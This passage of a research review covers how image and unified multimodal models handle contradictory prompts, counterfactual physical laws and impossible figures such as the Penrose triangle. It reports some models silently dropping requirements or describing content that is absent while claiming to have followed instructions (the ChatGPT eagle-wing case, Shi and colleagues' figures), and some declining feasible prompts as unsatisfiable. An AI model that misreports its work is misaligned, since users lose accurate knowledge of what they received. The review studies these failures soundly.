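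| Say that it cannot be done | A message explaining the conflict | A message explaining the conflict |

A diffusion model on its own cannot give the last response, because denoising always ends in a picture. Only a system that can also produce text, such as a chatbot or a unified multimodal model, can explain the problem. Such a system could also draw a purple cup and say that it is a compromise, which many users would probably find more helpful than a refusal.

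When a prompt gives an object two colours, an image model is likely to put them on different parts, since a photograph captioned "a red and blue cup" usually shows them that way. *Predicated Diffusion* (2023) builds this interpretation into its method. For "a green and grey bird", it requires every part of the bird to be green or grey, but not both. A prompt for a cup that is "wholly red and wholly blue" rules out this split, but "wholly" may affect image models as weakly as "without" does.

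No published study seems to have given image models a large set of plain contradictions like the round square and counted how often they respond in each of these ways. Davis documents a related case from 2024, in which ChatGPT was asked to replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's. After the first correction, it drew a complete aeroplane and a complete eagle, but its message described the eagle wings as "replacing the traditional airplane wings". Although this request was not contradictory, the case shows that a system can add a second object and describe the result as if it had followed the instructions.

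GPT-4o introduced a contradiction that was not in the prompt when it drew a full coffee cup with holes in its sides. Davis had asked for the holes but not for any coffee, so the coffee probably came from the model's prior. GPT-4o called the picture "a visual contradiction" only after Davis had objected twice that it was physically impossible.

### Whether image systems recognise a contradiction

Abraham and colleagues included 104 contradictory prompts among the 509 in LogicVal, their benchmark of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. A logic program confirmed that no arrangement could satisfy them. For example, a prompt for three objects, at least four of them red, would be contradictory. Most were less obvious, since 69 of the 104 combined six rules. The researchers told the models to draw an empty scene if a description contradicted itself.

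Gemini-3-Pro-Image did this for about 23% of the contradictory prompts, and the other three models, including GPT-Image-2, almost never did. The test may underestimate Gemini, because people judged only the pictures it returned, and some of its failures to return one may have been refusals of contradictory prompts. It returned no picture for 185 of the 1,018 prompts, counting a short and a long wording of each. The two open models had a different disadvantage, because the researchers had fine-tuned them on scenes whose captions were always true.

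A system that often declines will sometimes be right by accident, so it also matters whether it declines prompts that can be drawn. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on 720 hard prompts about coloured shapes. They derived each prompt from an existing arrangement, so a correct picture was always possible. All four Gemini models still occasionally declined on the grounds that the instructions were unsatisfiable. The GPT models always drew something, but the best of them, GPT-Image-2.5, got only 21.4% of the prompts right.

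Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, measured both errors with 1,050 pairs of image edits, one possible and one impossible. In one pair, the model must draw a route through a maze. Turning one open cell into a wall makes the second version unsolvable. Other impossible requests refer to something missing from the picture, such as the third pond from the left when there is only one. The model may not add ponds, because an edit must leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

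Eight open unified models declined at most 1.7% of the impossible edits, even though the researchers counted a refusal in words as declining when the model then drew a picture. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits but declined 0.4% of the impossible ones.

The researchers then read the reasoning that five of the models wrote before drawing. Each model went ahead without mentioning the conflict in at least 96.8% of its responses. No model mentioned the conflict and then edited anyway in more than 2.9% of its responses. SenseNova-U1.0 usually changed the task, and in 48.1% of its responses it silently dropped the part it could not satisfy, for example by drying out the only pond. In about half of their responses, UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason described things that were not in the picture. BAGEL and Uni-CoT planned more than half of their edits without checking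 the picture.

These figures come closest to counting the responses in the table above. They suggest that at least some open models often drop a requirement without saying so. But the conflict here is between a request and a picture, so a model has to analyse the picture closely to find it. A model might more easily recognise a contradiction within the prompt itself, such as "a round square".

Telling the models that they could refuse made them refuse more, but often indiscriminately. BAGEL declined 55.0% of the impossible edits and 28.9% of the possible ones, and BAGEL-Canvas declined possible edits more often than impossible ones. In *Dissecting Dissonance* (Gao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a similar reminder worked better when models only had to answer in text. Without a reminder, GPT-4 pointed out 27.6% of the contradictions in its instructions, such as a request to translate one passage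 into two different languages. A warning about possible inconsistencies raised this to 72.0%, and GPT-4 wrongly reported a conflict in only 1.1% of ordinary exam questions. Those questions did not resemble the contradictory prompts, though, so they were probably an easier test of false alarms than Shi and colleagues' matched pairs.

Shi and colleagues also tried separate vision-language models that read each request and wrote instructions for an image editor. Without a reminder, the largest model flagged 38.6% of the impossible edits as impossible, but the editor drew a picture anyway. Recognising a contradiction therefore stops the editor only if the system uses that judgment to decide whether to draw.

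UniREdit-BAGEL was fine-tuned on 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible edits, with an explanation of the conflict for each impossible one. It then declined 93.0% of the impossible edits in the test and only 0.8% of the possible ones, and its success on possible edits rose to 74.3%. A version trained only on possible edits succeeded on 72.0% of them but declined just 0.3% of the impossible ones, so the ability to decline came from the impossible examples. The training and test sets covered the same seven categories of edit, and neither included plain contradictions such as a round square.

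## Drawing a world whose laws have been changed

If ice melted at 100 °C instead of 0 °C, water at room temperature would be frozen. A prompt for a picture of that world can describe the ice, which the model then only has to draw, or it can state only the new melting point. In that case the model also has to infer that the water is frozen, because a room is usually at about 20 °C, which is below 100 °C.

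A model may wrongly draw liquid water whether the prompt gives only the changed melting point or states that the water is solid. In the first case, the model may have failed to infer that the water would be solid, or inferred it and drawn the familiar liquid anyway. Comparing results from the two prompts helps separate these explanations. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark, CF-World, on this comparison. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns from experience to expect food from the farmer but is killed for Thanksgiving.

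### Three prompts for each scenario

CF-World has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, based on laws that schools commonly teach to children aged about 11 to 14. Each scenario has a factual prompt for the scene under the real law, an explicit prompt that changes the law and describes the result, and an implicit prompt that only changes the law. Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, wrote the candidates. Five of the paper's authors reviewed 3,000 of them and kept those that at least two reviewers approved.

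Some implicit prompts are still open to dispute. One describes a person wading in a swimming pool when water has infinitely strong surface tension. Lei and colleagues expect the person to walk on top of the water, but "wading" normally means walking with one's legs in it.

Two judge models, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, score each picture from 0 to 1 by answering a set of questions. Between 50% and 67% of the score depends on whether the main subject follows the law in the prompt, and most of the rest on whether the surroundings do. Visual quality accounts for 4% to 14%.

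If a model's factual picture scores below 0.5, CF-World sets its explicit and implicit scores for that scenario to zero, so that a badly drawn scene does not pass for a changed world. Lei and colleagues chose 0.5 because it best matched people's judgments of whether the main subject was recognisable, agreeing with them on 94% of 150 pictures. But the rule also widens the gap between factual and counterfactual scores. A model that fails 15% of the factual pictures cannot score above 0.85 on explicit prompts, however well it draws them. The rule probably lowers the open models' counterfactual scores more, because their factual scores are lower, but the paper does not report scores without it.

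### Where the scores drop

Lei and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Gemini judge: factual | Explicit | Implicit | Qwen judge: factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
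| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Every model did worse on explicit prompts, which change a law and describe the result, than on factual ones. They did worse still on implicit prompts, which change the law without describing the result. Under the Gemini judge, Nano Banana Pro's score fell by 0.17 from factual to explicit prompts and by another 0.09 from explicit to implicit. FLUX.2-dev's score fell by 0.35 and then 0.19. Both models therefore lost nearly twice as much when the law changed as when the description of the result was removed.

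The lowest scores may reflect almost no successes. A sharp picture of ordinary liquid water would still earn between 0.04 and 0.14 for visual quality, and Janus-Pro-7B's score of 0.11 on implicit prompts is in that range.

The large drop on explicit prompts is hard to interpret because CF-World has no prompts that describe the result without mentioning the law. "A block of ice on a kitchen table" is an easy request. If a model draws it correctly but fails when the prompt also discusses melting points and room temperature, the extra text caused the failure, and the model's prior against ice in kitchens has little to do with it. Other results, such as a person standing on a swimming pool, are unusual in themselves.

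Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the prompts and scoring questions, belongs to the same family as Nano Banana Pro and could favour it. The Qwen judge also ranked Nano Banana Pro first at all three levels, though its lead over GPT-Image-1.5 on explicit prompts was only 0.01. The two judges' scores are not directly comparable, because Lei and colleagues told Qwen to look for flaws and Gemini to overlook minor ones.

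Two members of the research team answered the same questions for 1,000 pictures by Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2-dev. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.85) and fairly well with Qwen (0.76) and Gemini (0.71). Gemini agreed with them much less on FLUX.2-dev's pictures (0.58) than on Nano Banana Pro's (0.84), so its scores for FLUX.2-dev are less certain. The study includes no check of whether the questions were good.

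Lei and colleagues also suggest that stronger knowledge of the real world can make a changed world harder to draw. Their main example is Qwen-Image, which beat FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts but lost to it on explicit ones when Qwen judged the pictures. When Gemini judged them, FLUX.2-dev was ahead on both. Across the 14 models, the usual pattern is the opposite of what they suggest, since the four commercial systems score best at every level.

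These are no longer the newest models. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) includes GPT-Image-2.5, Qwen-Image-3.0 and Nano Banana 2 in its comparison, none of which CF-World covers.

### Rules, rare pairs and rewording

To find out why models fail, Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the ten open models. One uses 198 prompts about 33 rules, with simple symbols in place of detailed scenes. For example, gravity might pull left, right or upwards. Another takes 113 rare pairs of concepts from the collection by Zhao and colleagues, who studied combinations such as iced coke in a tea cup, and matches each with a common pair.

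The last test replaces the names of key objects or properties in the explicit prompts with descriptions. "Ice" might become "a hard, clear solid". If the name itself leads the model to draw a familiar picture, the description should work better.

| Model | Lei and colleagues' label | Real rules | Changed rules | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Gain from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Diffusion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
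| Z-image | Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SANA 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Show-o2 | Unified | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Unified | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| OmniGen2 | Unified | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | Unified | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
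| BAGEL-CoT | Unified | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Unified | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is reasoning about rules, and that combining unusual visual elements is a smaller problem. The low scores for symbolic rules support this, but scores were low even when the rules were real, with the best model reaching only 0.61. Changing the rules made little difference for most models. Nine of the ten kept at least 76% of their score, and Qwen-Image kept all of it. On rare pairs of visual elements, the models kept 84% to 93% of their score for common pairs.

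The paper says that rule scores "collapse to 0.37" of their factual value, but that figure describes only Janus-Pro-7B, whose score fell from 0.19 to 0.07. The other models seem to draw abstract rules poorly whether the rules are true or false. Their similar scores in the two conditions don't show that they are good at setting real laws aside, because a model whose images were unaffected by the rule could also get similar scores in both.

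### Do diffusion and unified models fail differently?

Rewording helped every model a little. Lei and colleagues infer from the pattern of gains that diffusion models and unified models have different faults. They argue that priors in diffusion models are attached to particular words, so a description can get around them, while priors in unified models are attached to the concepts themselves and persist however the prompt is worded. If so, better prompts or encoders might fix a diffusion model but not a unified one.

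The results do not support the distinction. The gains range from 0.02 to 0.09 for the diffusion models and from 0.01 to 0.06 for the unified ones. The averages are 0.045 and 0.032, but the diffusion average falls to 0.030 without FLUX.2-dev. Scores on explicit prompts also vary across five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.023, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance. Even a real gain could come from the extra detail in a description rather than from the missing noun.

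The categories also overlap. Lei and colleagues count Lumina-DiMOO as unified, and the title of its paper describes it as a diffusion model. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL as a combination of a language model with diffusion and counts Qwen-Image as unified.

### What reasoning before drawing adds

BAGEL-CoT is BAGEL run in a mode that writes out reasoning before it draws. Over five seeds, with Qwen as the judge, the reasoning raised BAGEL's average score from 0.798 to 0.875 on factual prompts, from 0.295 to 0.435 on explicit prompts and from 0.172 to 0.285 on implicit prompts. These gains are much larger than the variation between seeds.

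However, the gain was slightly larger on explicit prompts (0.140) than on implicit ones (0.113), even though explicit prompts need no deduction. The written passage must therefore help with more than deduction, perhaps by restating the result more clearly. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule, since better factual pictures lead to fewer scores of zero.

Reasoning has a clearer effect when the rule is arbitrary. In one of Niu and colleagues' tasks, the letter A represents the number 1, the number 1 represents a cat, and the model must draw the animal that A represents. A companion prompt uses the same rules but has a different answer, and the model must get both right. BAGEL never succeeded without written reasoning, but with it solved 75% of the pairs at the easiest level and 46% at the hardest. The answer here is an ordinary cat, so once the model has worked it out, its prior doesn't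 make the picture hard to draw, as it does with frozen water at room temperature.

Niu and colleagues then tried to train BAGEL to do this without writing out its reasoning first. They had the model solve arithmetic prompts with written reasoning, such as drawing as many erasers as "3 - 2", and fine-tuned it on the successful pictures without the reasoning. Its success rate on the easiest problems when drawing directly rose from 7% to 29%, about half of the 60% it reached with written reasoning.

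Correct reasoning does not guarantee a correct picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, tested eight open unified models on prompts that imply their target without stating it, for example by describing a hat that someone later removes. They compared three ways of using the same model:

| What BAGEL received before drawing | Correct pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 6.6 |
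| The original prompt, its own reasoning and its final description | 17.8 |
| Its final description only | 62.6 |

BAGEL's reasoning was right 93.4% of the time, so most of the failures in the middle row happened after it worked out the answer. All eight models did best with the final description alone. Prompt length explains little of this, since repeating BAGEL's description eight times lowered its score only to 56.6%. Yang and colleagues found that BAGEL, while drawing, gave the intermediate reasoning more than half as much attention as the final description. A passage about someone taking off a hat still contains the word "hat", which probably affects the picture much as "lamp" does in "a desk without a lamp".

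The same thing could happen with changed laws, because reasoning about a new melting point is likely to mention liquid water. The implicit prompt already refers to it indirectly. One experiment would be to run CF-World's implicit prompts through a language model and give the image model only the resulting description, such as a block of ice on a table.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) examined what the image generator gains from the text. They used 215 prompts that describe something without naming it and scored the pictures from 0 to 2. BAGEL's own reasoning, which averaged 131 words, raised its score by 0.40. Irrelevant photographic advice of about the same length lowered it by 0.05. A 30-word description by a separate language model did about as well as BAGEL's reasoning.

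The generator therefore seems to need a description of what to draw, not the steps that led to it. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning is still needed to work out that description. Reasoning can also introduce errors. When BAGEL was given the prompt "a bird embodying French heritage", its reasoning led to a spaniel in a palace. Of the details that a plan can specify, only colour appeared reliably in the picture. A control with the same details in the prompt showed that this limit comes from the generator.

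Image models often draw the wrong picture even from a good description. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests factual knowledge, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light. When the researchers rewrote 240 prompts as direct visual instructions that supplied the facts, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 27.1% to only 40.8%. For prompts that required reasoning, it rose from 13.2% to 26.3%. Yu and colleagues caution that rewriting also changes how many instructions the model has to follow, so the gain may not come entirely from knowledge the model had failed to use.

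Reasoning may explain part of the commercial systems' lead on CF-World. Under the Gemini judge, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 scored almost the same on explicit prompts, but Nano Banana Pro was 0.11 ahead on implicit ones. Nano Banana Pro reasons before it draws. GPT-Image-1.5 apparently doesn't, since The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes a later model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, as OpenAI's first image model with built-in reasoning. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and GPT-Image-1.5 still scored far above every open model on implicit prompts.

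Commercial systems also lead on visual puzzles, such as mazes, that a model must answer by drawing. In *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Nano Banana Pro averaged 59.7 on a rubric for these puzzles, compared with 37.6 for GPT-Image-1 and 16.8 for BAGEL. These are different models, so the gaps do not show how much written reasoning contributes. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tries to replace written reasoning with reasoning in the model's internal vectors. This method beat BAGEL by seven percentage points on GenEval, which does not test changed laws.

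### Implausible events in video

A video can show events unfolding under a changed law, while a still picture can only show the result. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five video models on 100 implausible prompts, such as a barking cat or shattered glass that reassembles itself. Two people answered 1,364 yes-or-no questions about the videos, deciding unclear cases in the model's favor.

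On average, the models scored 0.79 for reversed social roles, 0.75 for biology, 0.73 for physics and 0.65 for changes to the flow of time. Runway Gen-4.5 scored highest overall, at 0.84. These figures can't be compared with CF-World's, because many of the questions concern ordinary parts of the scene. The models showed the right subject far more reliably (0.90) than the right action (0.59).

BRITE's prompts describe the strange event itself, as CF-World's explicit prompts do, so they do not test whether a model can deduce the consequences of a new law. BRITE also has no matching set of ordinary prompts, so the low scores for actions may reflect difficulty with movement of any kind, not just impossible movement.

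## Drawing objects that cannot exist in three dimensions

Impossible figures such as the Penrose triangle are impossible because of their shape alone, so no change to gravity or melting points would make them possible. A block of ice that stays frozen in a warm room, by contrast, breaks a law of nature but has an ordinary shape. To draw an impossible figure, an image model has to draw every part correctly and join the parts in a way that no solid object allows.

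### Acceptable parts and false connections

The artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew the first impossible triangle in 1934, according to Scientific American's *Sculpting the Impossible*. A 1954 lecture by the artist M. C. Escher led Roger Penrose, who did not know of Reutersvärd's drawing, to rediscover the triangle. He and his father, Lionel, published it in *Impossible Objects* (Penrose and Penrose, 1958), which explains that each part of the drawing is acceptable as a picture of an ordinary solid, but "false connexions" between the parts make the whole impossible. A viewer who follows the bars has to keep revising how far away the object seems to be. The article also shows a staircase that goes down all the way round and arrives back where it started.

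Impossible figures are impossible in different ways. *Putting order in the impossible* describes two broad classes, multibars (or "impossible polygons") and striped figures. The Penrose triangle is a multibar with three bars, and its surfaces are clear even though their depths conflict. In the three-pronged fork, an area that is solid at one end is empty background at the other, so it is unclear even which parts of the page show the object.

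### Adding up the depths

Dodik, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Meschers*, describe exactly how the depths in an impossible object conflict. They wanted to let artists shade and edit such objects on a computer. Ordinary 3D graphics represent a surface as a mesh of small triangles and store three coordinates for each corner, but an impossible object has no consistent set of depths to store. Their format, the mescher, stores only each corner's position on the screen and the change in depth from one end of each edge to the other.

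Call the change from corner p to corner q ζ(pq). Around each small triangle, the changes must sum to zero:

ζ(pq) + ζ(qr) + ζ(rp) = 0

The sum around each triangle must be zero. Otherwise the triangle could not exist, and the computer could not work out which way it faces. The sum around the outline of any larger patch without a hole is then also zero. Adding up the triangles counts each inner edge twice, in opposite directions, so the inner edges cancel and only the outline remains. A loop around a hole has no complete patch inside it, so its sum need not be zero.

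The Penrose triangle depends on this exception. In a simplified version, each bar is a single edge that recedes by one unit. If the first corner has depth 0, the bars end at depths of 1, 2 and 3. But the third bar ends at the first corner, so the changes in depth around the loop sum to 3 instead of 0. The same happens with height in the endless staircase, where four flights that each go down one metre sum to −4.

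A standard result, the Hodge decomposition, separates the inconsistency from the rest of the shape:

ζ = dz + ω

The first part, dz, contains the changes that come from giving every corner an ordinary depth z, so the edge from p to q gets z(q) − z(p). These changes sum to zero around every loop, because the loop adds each corner's depth once and subtracts it once. The second part, ω, is called the harmonic part, and it carries whatever the loop around the hole has left over. The object can exist in three dimensions only if ω is zero. For a single loop of three equally weighted bars, ω is just the average change:

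| Loop of three bars | Depth changes | Sum | Ordinary part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle parallel to the screen | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tilted triangle | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Penrose triangle | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Uneven impossible triangle | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Removing the harmonic part from the Penrose triangle leaves a flat shape. This fits an earlier result that Dodik and colleagues cite, in which a program built ordinary 3D objects from drawings of impossible ones. The objects came out flattened and no longer looked impossible.

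A picture can look impossible even when its harmonic part is zero. One of Dodik and colleagues' examples, called Window, has crossing bars whose edges place them all at the same depth, so ω is zero. It looks impossible because the middle of one bar covers the middle of another that should be level with it. To represent this, the mescher needs a separate record of which surfaces lie in front.

The test also depends on how a viewer interprets the picture, because the same drawing could show a sculpture with a hidden gap or bend. The figure is impossible only if the bars are straight and the corners really join, which is how people usually see it.

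### What the figure demands of an image model

Most of a Penrose triangle is easy to draw because each corner is an ordinary joint. Under distant light like sunlight, the shading of a flat face depends only on which way it points. Dodik and colleagues can therefore light a mescher, their digital model of an impossible object, from any direction without deciding how far away each part is. They cannot do this with a nearby lamp, because its effect also depends on where each surface is, so a prompt for a Penrose triangle on a desk under a lamp has no single correct pattern of light.

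The hard part of drawing an impossible figure is joining its parts into a closed loop. Photographs show real objects, whose depth changes sum to zero around every loop, so training on them rewards a model for consistent layouts. To draw a new impossible figure, the model has to set up a contradictory layout in the early denoising steps, then make every corner and face look solid in the later steps without repairing the contradiction.

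A model may be able to draw a Penrose triangle simply by copying the standard figure from memory. Asking for one made of brick or bread changes the surface but not the layout. The figure can also be drawn without representing depth, because it consists of three identical L-shaped pieces, each turned 120° from the last.

A test of whether a model can construct an impossible figure would need layouts the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as a five-bar loop with a specified joint at each corner. It would also need to ask for a second version of each figure that could exist in three dimensions and differs at only one crossing or joint. Otherwise, a model that often draws joints incorrectly could pass by accident, as weak image models sometimes did with "a non-red cup". A model that could draw both versions on request would show some control over the contradiction.

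Software might eventually help score such a test. Dodik and colleagues started with a doughnut-shaped mescher and had a program adjust it until it matched a picture of a Penrose triangle. The result had a nonzero harmonic part, so the program had recovered an impossible object from the picture. They call this a proof of concept, and the lighting was known and fixed. Generated pictures usually have unknown lighting and cluttered backgrounds, so for now people would probably have to trace the bars.

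### Accidental errors in perspective and shadows

Image models also produce inconsistent geometry when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The parallel edges of buildings in a photograph of a straight street run towards a single vanishing point, but in a generated image one roofline may run towards a different point.

In 2022, the forensic scientist Hany Farid examined pictures by DALL-E 2 and found shadows and reflections that did not fit the rest of the scene. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, first posted in 2023 by Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, showed that software could often recognise generated images from geometric clues alone, including how objects relate to their shadows. Another team tried to improve perspective in 2023 by training a model with a penalty for edges that did not line up with the vanishing points. Their model needed a depth map of the desired picture, which users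 rarely have.

*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) reports vanishing-point errors in pictures by DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1 and in a video frame by Sora. The paper's tool lets a user correct an error by marking the vanishing point, the faulty outline and the correct outline, which takes at least five taps. A version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 then redraws only the area between the two outlines. The researchers trained this version on about 50,000 street images of London, with a penalty that concentrates on edges pointing almost exactly at a vanishing point.

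The test used 350 generated images, mostly of buildings along straight roads, in which the researchers had marked inconsistent outlines. Detection software then measured how closely the edges agreed with the marked vanishing points. The table gives the percentage within 3° and within 10° of the target.

| Model that made the images | Within 3°, original | Within 3°, corrected | Within 10°, original | Within 10°, corrected |
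|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 70.0 | 77.2 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| PixArt-α | 76.0 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 97.2 |

These figures suggest that most of the errors were small, since over 90% of the originals were already within 10°. They don't measure how often the three models make perspective errors, because the researchers annotated the images for correction. Redrawing the same areas without the outlines barely helped, raising the 3° figure for Stable Diffusion from 61.0% to 64.3% and slightly lowering the one for FLUX.1-dev.

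A vanishing-point error is much weaker than the contradiction in a Penrose triangle. Okumura and colleagues point out that viewers cannot tell from one picture which edges are parallel in three dimensions. A street with two vanishing points where there should be one could be an accurate picture of a slightly crooked building. The depth changes would then sum to zero around every loop, and the harmonic test would detect no error. The picture is implausible because people expect buildings to have parallel edges.

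Newer systems still struggle with difficult spatial prompts. GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues' collection of very hard prompts, includes a category on perspective and the unfolding of solid objects, with tasks such as drawing a picture in three-point perspective. GPT-Image-2.5 had the best result for an image model, meeting all the requirements for 18.4% of the prompts, though this fell to 16.5% when the researchers ran it again. Nano Banana Pro scored 11.2% and Seedream 5.0 Pro 9.9%.

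OpenAI's models have improved in this category, from 1.3% for GPT-Image-1 to 10.7% for GPT-Image-1.5 and 10.1% for GPT-Image-2. But GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 were among the five models that Hu and colleagues used to filter out easy prompts, which may have lowered their scores. Part of the later rise to 18.4% could therefore come from the choice of prompts. Because easy prompts were removed, these scores also don't measure how often models get perspective wrong in everyday pictures.

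Shadows and reflections fall partly under another category, physical consistency, which includes optics, gravity and mechanical stress. Seedream 5.0 Pro had the best score of any image model in this category, 13.8%. GPT-Image-2.5, which led in spatial tasks, scored 8.1%. Hu and colleagues do not report a separate score for shadows.

### Asking for an impossible picture

A brief search found no systematic tests in which researchers ask image models for many impossible figures and count the successes. GenOlympiad is unlikely to fill this gap because it told the language model that proposed its tasks to choose pictures that could already have existed, which discourages impossible objects. Its counterfactual prompts mostly concern behaviour and conventions, such as a football captain who celebrates finishing last.

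In a trial they ran while designing the benchmark, Hu and colleagues asked for four objects in front of a bathroom mirror, with their left-to-right order reversed in the reflection. A mirror seen from the front keeps that order, so the requested image is physically impossible. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream both drew it as requested. They may not have had to override any knowledge of optics, since the idea that mirrors swap left and right is common. The prompt also stated exactly what the reflection should show.

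Both models failed to draw an earphone cable wound once around a pen, passing over the pen on the left and under it on the right, with no break in the cable. This arrangement is physically possible, but many impossible figures need the same control over which part lies in front at each crossing. A model that cannot reliably draw a possible arrangement of this kind will probably also have trouble drawing a specified impossible one, though it may well draw impossible ones unintentionally.

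An informal trial in March 2026 shows how hard the results are to judge. A user asked Nano Banana 2 six times for a realistic photograph of something physically impossible, and told it to avoid known illusions such as Escher's. Three of the six pictures showed interlocking wooden frames in a workshop, and the system's notes for one of them specified a "Penrose-style lattice". These look more like variations on a familiar figure than inventions. Another picture showed an artist beside a painting that was supposed to spill into the room, but nothing in it was impossible.

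The user had another AI model, Claude, rate the pictures. Claude gave the highest rating to a stone arch that starts in the foreground, passes behind a ceiling beam and ends in the far wall. Claude's stated reason was that one object cannot be both the nearest and the farthest thing in the room. But an arch that runs from the front of a room to the back can be both, and it could pass behind a beam on the way. The review describes no closed loop of inconsistent depths. The picture may still contain a contradiction, but the review does not establish one. Six pictures and one AI reviewer are too little evidence to estimate a success rate.

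### Imposing the geometry from outside

Researchers have had more success when they supply the impossible geometry themselves and use the model to fill in the appearance. In *Generative View Stitching*, Song, Stary and colleagues (2025) made a 120-frame video that travels around a version of the endless staircase. Their video model processes only eight frames at a time and follows a camera path the researchers set in advance. The path ends at a different height from where it starts, but the last frames have to match the first.

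Their method divides the video into short chunks and denoises all of them in parallel. It processes each chunk with the chunks just before and after it, which keeps the movement smooth. On alternate steps, it instead pairs chunks that are far apart in time but should show the same place, which closes the loop. In a test with an ordinary panorama, adding this pairing reduced a measure of mismatch between views of the same place from 0.96 to 0.14.

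The short window probably helps with the staircase, because each eight-frame stretch can show ordinary steps. The contradiction exists only across the whole circuit, as in the drawing by Penrose and Penrose. Song and colleagues chose by hand which distant chunks to pair, and they demonstrate the staircase without reporting a success rate. The demonstration shows that a video model can generate convincing pieces of an impossible route, but not that it could plan the route from a prompt.

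Feldman and Shocher (2026), in *Moore, Escher, Penrose*, impose a different kind of loop on still pictures. They imitate Escher's *Print Gallery*, in which a man looks at a print of a town that contains the gallery where he stands. The picture contains itself rather than showing a solid with conflicting depths. Even the "Penrose" in the title refers partly to the generalized inverse, a mathematical operation that the method uses.

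The geometry starts with a picture that repeats when enlarged. Measure each point from the centre as a complex number z = x + iy, and let s(z) be the colour there. A picture that contains a copy of itself at 1/λ of its size satisfies s(λz) = s(z). The twisted picture takes its colour at point w from the original picture as follows:

y(w) = s(w^β), where β = 1 − i(ln λ)/(2π)

One full turn around the centre adds 2πi to the logarithm of w. Multiplying by β turns this into 2πi + ln λ, so the matching point in the original makes one full turn and moves outwards by a factor of λ. Since the original repeats at that factor, the colours match and no seam appears. A trip around the centre therefore changes the scale but ends at the same place, much as a trip around the Penrose triangle changes the depth. With λ = 256, the value for Escher's print, each inner copy is about 1/23 the size of the one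 around it and turned by about 158°.

Feldman and Shocher apply this to FLUX.1-dev without retraining it. They found that twisting a finished picture leaves buildings and objects badly connected, because the model has no chance to adapt them. Twisting it only during generation has another problem, since later denoising may "repair" the distortion. This is direct evidence of the pull towards ordinary layouts, at least in this model. Their solution is to alternate between the twisted and untwisted versions during a run of 128 steps:

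| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–18 | The model denoises normally |
| 19–40 | After each step, the program copies the scene into its own centre at a smaller size |
| 41 | The program twists the picture |
| 50 | The program untwists it, so the model can develop the scene in a familiar form |
| 97 | The program twists it again, and the model finishes the details |

Each time the program changes the picture, it edits the model's current estimate of the finished image and then adds fresh noise. The untwisting step also restores the exact repetition by keeping one band of the picture and rebuilding the rest from it.

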